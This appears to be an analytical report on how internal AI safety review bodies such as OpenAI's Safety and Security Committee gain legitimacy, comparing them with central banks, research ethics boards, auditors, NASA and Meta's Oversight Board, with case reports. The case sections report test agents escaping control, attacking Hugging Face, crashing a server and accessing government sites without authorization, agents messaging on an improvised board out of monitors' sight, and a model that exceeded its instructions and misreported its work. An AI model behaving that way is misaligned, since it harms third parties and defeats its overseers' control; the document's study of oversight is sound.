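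An internal review body's charter should state in advance whether executives must convince it that a decision is right or only that they made it carefully. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt even a release that the company's thresholds would permit, so it has room for very searching review, but nothing OpenAI has published commits it to either standard. Without a stated standard, a chief executive cannot tell which case she has to make.

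### Central banks and Tucker's conditions

Congress set the Federal Reserve's goals of stable prices and maximum employment and can change them by passing a law. The Fed can raise interest rates against the government's wishes, but it cannot veto a budget. It publishes minutes, and its chair testifies to Congress twice a year. Governors have 14-year terms, and by statute the President may remove them only for cause.

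Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out in *Unelected Power* (2018) to explain when this kind of independence is acceptable. He began from the view that too much government power lies in unelected hands. He considered the usual defence of independent central banks insufficient after the financial crisis, when they acquired new regulatory powers and began to steer credit. He wrote that "the people have to be let in somehow" (quoted in Five Books, *Unelected Power*).

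His conditions for handing power to insulated officials read as follows when applied to a safety committee such as the SSC.

1. Lawmakers can state a clear goal and check progress towards it. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is fairly specific. Its interpretation of "safety and security", which marks the edge of the SSC's power, is not public, and no legislature wrote either one.
2. The public's preferences are reasonably stable. Hardly anyone wants a model to help start an epidemic. People disagree much more about how much useful medicine they would give up to reduce the chance of one.
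3. Elected politicians would struggle to keep their own promise to pursue the goal. With managers in place of politicians, this is the committee's best condition, since a rival's launch creates the kind of temptation that Rogoff's strict central banker resists.
4. The tools work, and experts outside the agency can judge how it uses them. A block certainly stops the company's own release, though not a rival's. Plenty of outside experts could assess the decision but they rarely see the test results.
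5. The agency does not make major choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values. A committee passes if it confines itself to a few catastrophic harms. Ruling on military contracts or a model's political answers would take it well outside this limit.
6. The legislature is able to supervise the agency. Two attorneys general can supervise the SSC in part, but no legislature regularly questions its members.

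The committee fits the reasons for insulating decision-makers from pressure well, but it largely lacks the democratic authorisation that Tucker wanted in exchange. A company can improve that fit by drafting a better charter, but it cannot supply democratic authorisation by itself.

Tucker also set conditions for how an agency should work. Lawmakers should set its powers and voting procedures, and the agency should publish the principles it will follow, report enough for others to judge its work, and know beforehand what happens if a crisis takes it beyond its mandate. A review body could easily meet most of these conditions. Its charter might, for example, name who decides whether to release a model the body has blocked if hospitals under cyberattack urgently need it.

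In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker distinguished between insulation from the legislature and insulation from the elected executive, which comes from job security and control over policy tools. According to Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, he thought delegation had gone too far in some areas but that agencies responsible for financial resilience might have too little protection. A review body could have both faults at once, with too much discretion over questions of value and too little protection when it has to stop a dangerous launch.

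### Research ethics committees

Institutional review boards, the committees that American universities and hospitals use to review research on people, are a closer match for a release veto. Under the federal rule 45 CFR 46.112, officials of the institution may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has rejected. Under a similar rule, an AI developer's chief executive could decline to release a model that the review body had cleared but could not release one that it had blocked.

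The rule is part of a set of regulations covering research that federal agencies conduct or fund. An ethics committee needs at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. It must give the researcher written reasons for a rejection and a chance to respond. The regulations provide no appeal to a higher body and largely let the institution appoint and remove members.

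Research ethics committees weigh the risks to participants against the likely benefits, but the regulations tell them to leave out the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as its effects on public policy. A release review at an AI developer is mostly about long-range effects on people who took no part in the testing. Ethics committees are therefore a good precedent for how a veto is structured, but a much weaker one for what the veto covers.

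Carl Schneider, a professor of law and medicine, would warn against copying even the structure of research ethics committees. In *The Censor's Hand* (2015), he argued that they do more harm than good, because seriously harmful research is rare while the committees delay or spoil a great deal of research that could save lives. He called them censors because scholars need their permission to ask questions and gather information. They work from vague principles, mostly in private, without having to follow precedent or face an appeal. They also have an incentive to be cautious, since a committee that approves a fatal study can expect a scandal, while the patients who die because a good study started late can't be identified.

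The regulators have reinforced that incentive. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study, they suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University. No committee has faced a similar penalty for reviewing studies too slowly.

The philosopher Alex John London (2012) argued that research depends on the cooperation of many strangers, and that review before a study begins gives them some assurance that it has a sound purpose and will not exploit them. In his view, review also keeps careless researchers from damaging public trust for everyone else. This defence does not rely on the claim that participants need protection from their own choices. It suits AI well, because a developer that has an accident may bring suspicion on its competitors, and hospitals may be more willing to use a model if somebody other than its seller has cleared it.

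Schneider's argument about incentives is less convincing for AI developers. Members of an ethics committee lose nothing when a study starts late, but directors on a safety committee hear about a delayed release from colleagues, investors and staff, so they may be too lenient rather than too strict. His complaints about procedure do apply, and a company could answer them with a written standard, published reasons and an appeals process. Whether ethics committees delay good research is a statistical question, as is the effect of risk officers in banks.

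### Risk officers, auditors and NASA's engineers

A bank's chief risk officer watches for dangers that the people making the loans and trades would prefer to overlook. The Federal Reserve requires the largest American banks to have one, who reports to both the chief executive and a risk committee of directors. The officer usually has no legal power to stop a transaction, but she can take her objection past the chief executive to the committee, which may be enough to stop it. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, recommends that the board approve her dismissal and that the bank generally disclose it and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

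An external auditor cannot stop a company from doing business but can refuse to certify its accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept a listed American company's accounts if the auditor has given an adverse opinion. Management cannot switch to a friendlier auditor by itself, because a committee of independent directors hires and fires the auditor. The company must also announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose recent disagreements, and the departing auditor must state publicly whether the company's disclosure is correct. An AI developer could easily copy this disclosure rule for members of a review body who resign or are removed.

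NASA went further after the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged the left wing at launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The accident investigators concluded that the managers responsible for schedule and cost also had too much control over safety requirements. They recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could grant waivers to fly without meeting one.

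This is a good place to put a veto because managers have to persuade the authority. A launch must meet the existing requirements unless the authority agrees to an exception, so the authority does not have to show that the launch would be dangerous. A review body could likewise control the filter test and any exceptions to it without deciding on the release as a whole.

NASA set up such an authority and soon reorganised it, giving more of the work to engineers at its regional centres. These engineers report outside the project they check, and a disagreement can go up to the agency's administrator. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety declined to endorse the launch of the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might come off the tank again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not press the objection, since the crew could shelter on the International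 Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* flew in July and returned safely.

One safe flight does not show that Griffin judged the risk correctly, but everyone knew who had objected, why, and who had accepted the risk. Identifying the person who overrides an objection preserves accountability, and an AI developer's charter could require this even if it gave management the last word.

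### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the nearest private precedent because it rests on a charter instead of a statute. Meta, then called Facebook, designed it to hear appeals against decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Under the charter (Oversight Board, 2023), the Board can instruct Meta to restore or delete a post, and Meta must comply unless that would break the law. The Board must explain each decision in writing. It also advises Meta on its content policies, but Meta may reject this advice. The Board has only the powers listed in the charter.

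The designers tried to make the Oversight Board independent. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) described a trust that would handle the Board's money and formally appoint and remove members. People who commented on the draft charter wanted clearer rules on removal, according to Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019). The final charter bars trustees from removing a member for a decision about content. Under the current bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), removal requires a breach of the code of conduct, a two-thirds vote of the other members and the trustees' consent. Meta cannot amend the charter unless majorities of both the trustees and the Board agree, which is better protection than most review bodies at AI developers have.

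Meta still selects the trustees and decides how much to give after its initial grant. It can decline the Board's requests for information, for instance because it thinks the Board does not reasonably need the information. The Board also has no authority over whole services such as WhatsApp.

The difference between a post and a policy mattered on 7 January 2025, when Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme, starting in the United States, and replace it with notes written by users, as the Associated Press reported in *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025). Meta also loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. It did not consult the Oversight Board, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'*. In April, when the changes were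 already in force, the Board complained in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure".

Meta did ask for advice later, but on a narrower question, and whoever writes the question decides much of what an adviser can say. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026) records a request for factors to consider when deciding which countries to exclude as the notes expanded abroad. In March 2026, in *Board Provides Country-Level Factors to Guide Community Notes Rollout*, the Board answered that the notes could improve online debate but could contribute to serious harm under repressive governments, in some elections and during conflicts. It did not assess the original decision to end fact-checking in the US, as MLex noted in *Meta warned that community notes may fall short in tackling misinformation* (2026).

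The Board also asked Meta to report to it every six months on the criteria for choosing countries and how Meta had applied them. Meta classed this recommendation as "implementing in part". On 10 September the Oversight Board (2026) responded to Meta's plan to test the notes in 16 Latin American countries. It credited the company with following its advice to test before expanding, but said it had not yet received the first report.

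A count of accepted advice looks much better. Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. This figure gives a small change of wording the same weight as a new policy, and it leaves out decisions on which Meta never consulted the Board. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) was still asking for public measures of how well Meta protects elections, which it had first requested after Brazil's 2022 election. In the same statement, it criticised Meta for removing an account belonging to the "No Kings" protest movement in the US and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president.

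Funding may be the more serious weakness, because Meta can stop paying for the Board even though nobody can remove a member for an unwelcome ruling. In 2024 Meta promised the Board at least $30 million a year for three years. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026 that Meta had cut the Board's funding and told members it might stop paying after 2028. The next month Meta committed a further $13 million to fund the Board through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*.

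Quartz (2026) reported that members of Meta's Oversight Board had offered their experience to generative AI companies. Working for them would require changes to the Board's legal documents, and Meta had so far declined to move forward, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. A body funded by several developers would be harder for any one of them to weaken by withdrawing money.

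Legal scholars disagreed about the Board before it had decided any cases. Kate Klonick, who watched Facebook's staff design it, described its independence in the *Yale Law Journal* (2020) as limited but real, and saw it as a way for users to take part in decisions that the company had made alone. Evelyn Douek (2019) expected it to hear only a tiny fraction of disputes. She thought its value would lie in exposing weak policies and making Facebook justify itself in public, much as courts in some countries can criticise a statute without striking it down. She later grew more doubtful about the court-like model, arguing that rulings on single posts reveal little about a system that makes millions of decisions a day.

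The events of 2025 support Douek's doubts more than Klonick's hopes, though they do not refute Klonick, who never claimed that the Board controlled policy. Abiri's objection, that good procedure cannot explain why Meta should hold power over speech at all, would stand even if Meta had followed every recommendation. Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) questioned whether the Board was staying independent in spirit, arguing that its first decisions after Meta's changes appeared more permissive towards harmful speech. That argument rests on only six decisions, and members may have changed their minds for good reasons of their own.

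A review body at an AI developer that can block a model but not a change in the rules could end up with roughly the power that the Oversight Board had in January 2025. It might have an unquestioned veto over each release while management relaxed the thresholds that determine which releases are dangerous enough to need review. OpenAI sends material changes in its newer framework to the SSC only "for oversight".

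### Checks with and without the law behind them

The table collects the answers. For AI developers, it uses the SSC, whose powers are among the strongest any developer has described.

| Check | What it can stop | Source of its mandate | Who can override it | Reasons it must give | Who can remove its members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | Enforcement of a statute or official act | Constitution | Congress and the states, by constitutional amendment; Congress alone if the ruling only interprets a statute | Published opinions by custom, often missing from emergency orders | Congress, by impeachment and conviction |
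| Federal Reserve | No single decision, but it can raise interest rates against the government's wishes | Statute | Congress, by statute | Minutes, recorded votes and testimony | The President, for cause under the statute |
| US research ethics committee | A study on people | Federal regulation | Nobody at the institution | Written reasons to the researcher | The institution |
| Bank chief risk officer | Usually nothing alone | Regulation at the largest banks, company policy elsewhere | Chief executive or board | Reports to both | The board |
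| External auditor | Certification of the accounts | Securities law and a contract | Nobody can dictate the opinion | A published opinion | A committee of independent directors, with public notice |
| NASA technical authority | A waiver from a technical requirement | Agency policy | The administrator | A record of the disagreement | NASA's leadership |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta's decision on a post | Company charter | Nobody on posts, unless the law forbids compliance; Meta on policy | A published explanation | Trustees, for breaches of the code of conduct |
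| AI developer's review body (OpenAI's SSC) | Release of a model | Resolution of the nonprofit's board, a contract, and agreements with two attorneys general | No stated rule; the nonprofit's board might narrow its powers after notifying California | None that OpenAI has published | The nonprofit's board |

The SSC can stop more than a risk officer can, but OpenAI has not published any requirement that the committee explain its decisions. Every other body in the table that can stop something on its own normally gives reasons to someone. This difference is easier to defend for a secret virus test than for the committee's general approach.

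Most of these checks rest on a constitution, statute or regulation, and the legislature that created them can correct them. A review body established by a company's charter has no such public origin. Its defenders might reply that auditors and risk officers worked under private arrangements before any law required them, and that nobody now thinks those early auditors acted illegitimately.

The history partly supports this. According to figures compiled by the economist George Benston, independent accountants already audited about 82% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926, seven years before Congress began to require audits for public share offerings. The British Parliament made audits compulsory for registered companies in 1844, dropped the requirement in 1856, and restored it in 1900. Many companies kept their auditors in between. People usually credit James Lam with being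 the first chief risk officer. He took the post at GE Capital in 1993, about two decades before the Federal Reserve required large banks to have one.

Ethics committees also started without a statute. The research hospital of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had a system of group review when it opened in 1953. In 1966 the US Public Health Service, the NIH's parent body, made committee review a condition of its grants. Congress passed a law on the subject in 1974, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

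A check can do respectable work before the law requires it. But early auditors and risk officers mostly reported their findings, and neither could veto a company's products. The auditors also served investors, who could protect themselves by withholding their money if they distrusted a company's accounts. Someone who might catch a virus has no similar way to refuse. The historical record is also biased toward private checks that lawmakers later adopted, because those that companies quietly dropped left fewer records.

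Ethics committees are the better precedent for a veto. Their veto spread because the Public Health Service funded the research and could withhold the money, not because universities volunteered to restrain themselves. A large customer or an insurer could put similar pressure on AI developers by refusing to buy or cover a model unless a review body with real power to block it had approved it.

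## Case reports of releases delayed or withheld

A case report describes one decision, including what reviewers blocked, when, and sometimes how managers responded. It can show that reviewers use their power to block releases, but not how often, because companies choose most of what outsiders hear about. It also can't show whether a block was right, because an unreleased model may have been dangerous or safe.

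### The two delays that Kolter described

On 12 May 2026, Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified in *Musk v. Altman*, in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. According to the trial transcript, quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, it had delayed a model because it asked questions or wanted more data before its final review. He said that the committee had met no pushback. Field and Lopatto (2026) also reported the two requests in their live coverage of the trial for The Verge.

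Six months earlier, Kolter had declined to tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted or mitigated a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The public learned only through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which was about something else, that the committee had used its power. As of April 2026, the committee itself had disclosed no delays.

Kolter did not publicly identify the two models, or say when the committee made its requests, on what grounds, or how long the delays lasted. The grounds matter because the arguments for a veto are strongest for catastrophic harms, and Kolter had told O'Brien that the committee's remit covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from bioweapons to the effects of chatbots on mental health. The length matters because a two-day delay might only mean that a report arrived late.

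Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Lopatto (2026) reported during Musk's testimony that the trial would not go into the safety details of any specific product. These limits may explain why nobody made Kolter name the models.

No public account connects his two requests, or the SSC itself, to one delay that OpenAI announced in July 2025. Sam Altman postponed a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish, a week before its launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported Altman's explanation that the team needed time for further safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, added that the company could not withdraw such a model once it was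 out. The SSC existed by then and had good reason to take an interest in an irreversible release, but Altman did not mention it.

Kolter testified under oath, but he did so during OpenAI's own case, which had begun the previous day (Schrager, *Altman defends OpenAI mission in Musk charitable trust trial*). OpenAI had an interest in showing that its nonprofit still controlled the business, and a safety committee that could delay releases without resistance was helpful evidence. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict does not show whether the committee is effective.

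The lack of pushback could have at least two explanations. Managers may have wanted to ship and disagreed with the committee, but complied because they accepted its right to decide, which would be good evidence of perceived legitimacy. Or the committee may have asked only for delays that managers were already willing to accept, perhaps because the engineers were behind schedule. To tell these apart, we would need to know what management had planned before each request. Kolter's testimony shows that the SSC can get a delay, but not that it has ever overruled anyone.

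His remark about the other delays may be more informative. If a model waits while the committee asks for data, management must be treating the committee's final review as a requirement for launch. In practice, that is closer to a right of approval than to a right to halt, whatever the terms of the unpublished contract between the nonprofit and the PBC. His remark also means that asking for information, a power that looks weak in a charter, has delayed OpenAI's models more often than formal requests have.

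The two requests don't show how often the committee asks for delays, because the number of reviews is unclear. Leadership briefs the committee on "major model releases", a term OpenAI has not defined publicly. Two delays in six reviews would suggest a much more demanding committee than two in sixty, although the lower rate could also mean that management had learned to fix problems before the reviews.

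### GPT-6.1 Astra and management's own restraint

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its instructions and for telling users what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported her explanation that OpenAI wants a model to persist when a task gets difficult, but a more persistent model may do things that nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models.

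The reports differ on how final the decision was. CBS News wrote that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model, whereas *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay and attributed the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. Neither mentioned the SSC or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and Jain spoke for the company's management. Unless evidence of the SSC's involvement emerges, the best reading is that management itself decided to hold the model back.

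A decision of that kind does not involve overruling, which requires two deciders who disagree. Officers who decline to ship their own product are using an authority that nobody in this debate disputes, and directors can dismiss them if the lost revenue was not worth it. Even Milton Friedman could have approved of the decision if releasing an unreliable model would have cost the owners more in the end.

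The SSC could still have exercised real authority without ruling on the model, because managers who expect a refusal may withdraw a model rather than submit it. The public record gives no way to check whether this happened. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at the time tracked three kinds of dangerous capability, which did not include GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed instructions. The SSC's broader remit over safety and security would probably cover that problem.

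OpenAI's earlier decision to slow the original Astra, in August, came closer to following a written rule. The company said that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required this. When managers stop because their own framework requires it, that gives at least modest support to the self-binding argument. But Not For Private Gain pointed out that the framework had never specified the safeguards a Critical-level model needed. OpenAI had to devise them while the model was in development, so management was deciding both that it had to stop and what would let it resume.

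Neither case shows much about how managers would act without outside scrutiny. OpenAI announced the August slowdown weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra a few days after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization, and one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The caution may have been both sincere and good publicity. A review body is most useful when caution would put the company at a disadvantage and bring it no credit, for instance when a rival is about to launch and only the company's engineers have seen the worrying test results.

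### The Hugging Face incident and decisions made before release

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came from experimental models that OpenAI was testing, so a veto over releases would not have prevented it. Not For Private Gain has compiled the main decisions from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the agents attacked Hugging Face the following weekend. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these evaluations.

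Agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI since 12 May, coincidentally the day Kolter testified about delaying releases.

The SSC may have had authority over some of these decisions, since its remit covers the development of models as well as their deployment. But it may not have known about them. OpenAI publicly describes the committee's briefings as tied to major releases, and no release was due on 7 July. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes or the crashed server. OpenAI has said only that the SSC would oversee the investigation afterwards.

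The decision to resume testing on 7 July was the most suitable of the known decisions for a review body to block. The agents had just broken something, the company had not yet attacked anyone else, and a pause of a week or two would have cost little compared with what followed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that the computing costs of investigating the hack alone were probably between $4 million and $15 million. But OpenAI resumed only three days after the crash, and four part-time directors could not have stepped in that quickly unless somebody had told them at once or a rule had kept the evaluation closed until they agreed.

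Extending a veto to tests like this one calls for caution. The evaluation was a safety measure, meant to find out how well the models could hack, and a company that stops such tests knows less about what it is preparing to sell. Managers and engineers also make far more decisions about tests than about releases, so a review body that tried to approve every test would either halt research or start approving tests without reviewing them. It could avoid most of these problems by setting a condition instead, such as requiring working monitors for any test of hacking ability.

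Yet the moral case for a check is no weaker because the product was unfinished. Hugging Face was not testing OpenAI's models and had agreed to none of the risk. If outsiders' interests justify blocking a release that could hurt them, they also justify blocking a test that could. By August, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and introduced new safeguards, which Fortune reported would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of the process. The company denied that these were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. The length of the pause and the added computing suggest that decisions about training now deserve the scrutiny that companies used to reserve for launches.

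### California's lawsuit against the Foundation

California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 is mostly about these testing decisions. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company missed or ignored warning signs in the weeks before, broke its internal policies, and gave his office little useful information in response to subpoenas. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

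OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the Attorney General's office. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported both sides' positions on 17 November, the day after Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court. The court had not then ruled on any of the claims.

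Bonta calls both defendants, the Foundation and the PBC, "OpenAI". The opening allegations do not depend on which organisation's staff decided to resume testing. The court may well distinguish between the two, since company law normally treats a parent and the business it controls as separate. But if the claims against the Foundation survive, it will have to answer for decisions that its safety committee may never have seen.

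The Foundation might argue in its defence that neither its directors nor the SSC knew about the warnings in June and July. This could help it against a claim that it acted knowingly, but it would also suggest that the oversight OpenAI promised the same Attorney General in 2025 had failed to detect the company's most serious safety problem. If the committee did know, the Foundation would have to explain why it let the tests continue. Documents that OpenAI produces for the case might show whether the committee knew.

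The lawsuit also partly counters the complaint that review bodies answer to nobody. A state official is trying to hold one such body's parent accountable for harm it did not prevent, which is the kind of accountability Rosenbacke and colleagues had in mind. This accountability is poorly targeted, however, because any penalty against the Foundation would come out of a charity's assets, while the four committee members would lose only reputation.

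The Foundation can now be sued whether or not it receives reports of escapes and suspended tests, so it has a strong reason to demand a prompt report of each one. Reporting eighty incidents would be manageable, even if the SSC could not investigate them all. But liability also gives the committee a new reason to block too much, because the Attorney General can sue over an attack on another company but not over patients waiting three months for a useful model. Research ethics committees face the same imbalance.

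### GPT-5.3-Codex and the Safety Advisory Group

In February 2026, OpenAI defended its newly released coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, partly by citing a review body's judgement. The model was the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards that the framework requires at that level against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research and hiding abilities. California's SB 53 obliges developers to follow their published frameworks, so the omission might have been illegal.

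Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI responded by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous". The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, citing indirect tests and "internal expert judgments, including from our Safety Advisory Group".

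The SAG reportedly contributed to the second part, the factual question of whether the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI did not say that the group had also interpreted the framework, and critics attacked that interpretation. Nathan Calvin of Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought it especially embarrassing to break a law that lets a company write its own plan and change it whenever necessary. Even a correct judgement that the model lacked autonomy would be irrelevant if the rule did not mention autonomy.

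OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and the Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker model had already led the world on tests of completing tasks alone. The SAG's members may have had good reasons for their view, but OpenAI leadership appoints them, and outsiders had to take the company's word for what they concluded. Alexander Bickel warned that a court lends its prestige to whatever it upholds. But a court normally publishes an opinion that others can criticise, whereas the SAG lent its prestige without publishing one.

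The dispute does not establish that OpenAI broke the law, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A more worrying problem for the legitimacy of review bodies is that managers can cite an advisory group's approval as authoritative while keeping the right to ignore its objections.

### Refusals at Microsoft, Google and Anthropic

Older cases at Microsoft and Google mostly involve sales to particular customers, not general releases. Microsoft requires its staff to submit a proposed use of AI for "sensitive uses" review if it could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. In April 2019, before the programme took its present form, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described two refusals at a Stanford conference, Reuters reported. A Californian law enforcement agency had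 wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras to scan the face of anyone they stopped. Microsoft refused because the software, trained mostly on pictures of white men, would have led officers to hold innocent women and people from minorities more often. The company also refused to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country with few political freedoms.

Smith presented these as the company's decisions. An internal committee called Aether was already advising Microsoft's leaders on such questions, and its co-founder Eric Horvitz had said a year earlier that the committee's work had cost Microsoft significant sales. This is strong evidence that Aether had influence but weaker evidence that it had a veto, since the leaders who accepted its advice could presumably have rejected it. In its May 2024 transparency report, Microsoft counted more than 900 submissions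 for sensitive-uses review since 2019. The SSC's record has no such total, but Microsoft's is not much help without the number of refusals.

Google provides a clearer example of a committee making the decision. In September 2021, Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that Google's cloud business had considered building an AI system to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. An ethics committee of managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project in October 2020, because a system that learned from past lending would probably repeat past discrimination. The committee then stopped all deals involving creditworthiness until someone could solve that problem. It had already turned down three similar proposals, and the cloud sales team was keen for a general ruling.

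There is again little sign that anyone resisted this block, although it seems to have had real commercial consequences. A general ruling can be convenient for a sales team, which no longer wastes weeks on deals that the committee will reject. Some committee members were also managers, so management was partly judging its own business. The committee's reasons are also easier to challenge than the reasons for refusing to help someone grow a virus. Legislators have passed laws against discrimination in lending, and a better system may help applicants whom banks wrongly turn down. When a committee at one of the world's largest cloud companies refuses a whole category of work, it decides who gains and who loses, and Paul Tucker wanted to leave such decisions to elected politicians.

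No review body was involved in Anthropic's best-known early case. As with GPT-6.1 Astra, the people in charge of the product chose to hold it back. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it, as it explained in an essay the following March. It did not announce the Long-Term Benefit Trust until 2023.

### How the cases became public

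The table lists the cases chronologically and includes two decisions to go ahead, so that the record is not limited to refusals.

| Date | Decision | Who made it | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| By April 2019 | Microsoft refuses facial recognition to a law enforcement agency and for a foreign capital | The company; the part of any review body is unclear | Its president's remarks at a conference |
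| October 2020 | Google's cloud business refuses a lending project | An internal ethics committee | A Reuters article 11 months later |
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic keeps the first Claude for research | Management | The company's essay a year later |
| July 2025 | OpenAI postpones an open-weight model | Altman announced it; no known part for the SSC | Altman's post on X |
| Unknown, before 12 May 2026 | OpenAI delays two models | Management, at the SSC's request | Kolter's testimony |
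| February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards | Leadership, citing the SAG's judgement | OpenAI's safety report and a watchdog's complaint |
| 7 July 2026 | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations | OpenAI staff; the SSC's part is unknown | Disclosures after the attack on Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | OpenAI slows Astra | The company, which named no decision maker | An announcement within days |
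| September 2026 | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Management | A Wall Street Journal report and a company statement |

OpenAI's own decisions to hold back releases became public within days, usually with an explanation from a senior executive. The SSC's requests came out in court, and the Google committee's vote came out almost a year afterwards. Companies have an obvious reason for this difference, since managers look responsible when they announce that they held back a model, but announcing that a committee stopped them would reveal that they had wanted to release it. A count of published cases would therefore tend to overstate how much of the caution came from managers rather than review bodies.

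None of the accounts above describes a case in which a review body refused a release that managers wanted, and the managers gave way while still believing the body was wrong. Such a case would be the most useful one for the question of legitimacy.

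## Case reports of review bodies bypassed, overridden or dissolved

Review bodies' defeats have been more public than their victories. In the best-known cases, a company or its partner tested a product without waiting for approval, went against the review body's advice, or closed the body down. One board that used its strongest power had to reverse itself within days. These cases probably make review bodies look weaker than they are, because newspapers report resignations but not quiet compromises.

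### The Indian test of GPT-4

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing search users in India before its joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) with OpenAI had approved it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the test in The New Yorker in April 2026. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that the users did not know what they were trying.

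In June 2024 Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the tests in India had not used any OpenAI model. But after the article appeared, he said that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the DSB had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later. Approval at that stage is a much weaker safeguard, because people have already been exposed to the model and a refusal can only end the test early.

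Microsoft assembled testers to "probe the raw model" as soon as it arrived in the summer of 2022, according to Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, whom Chambers quotes in Technology Record. This testing may have made the Indian test safer, but Microsoft still decided alone after the two companies had agreed to decide together. It could do so because it already had the model and a search engine to put it in, and the agreement was the only constraint.

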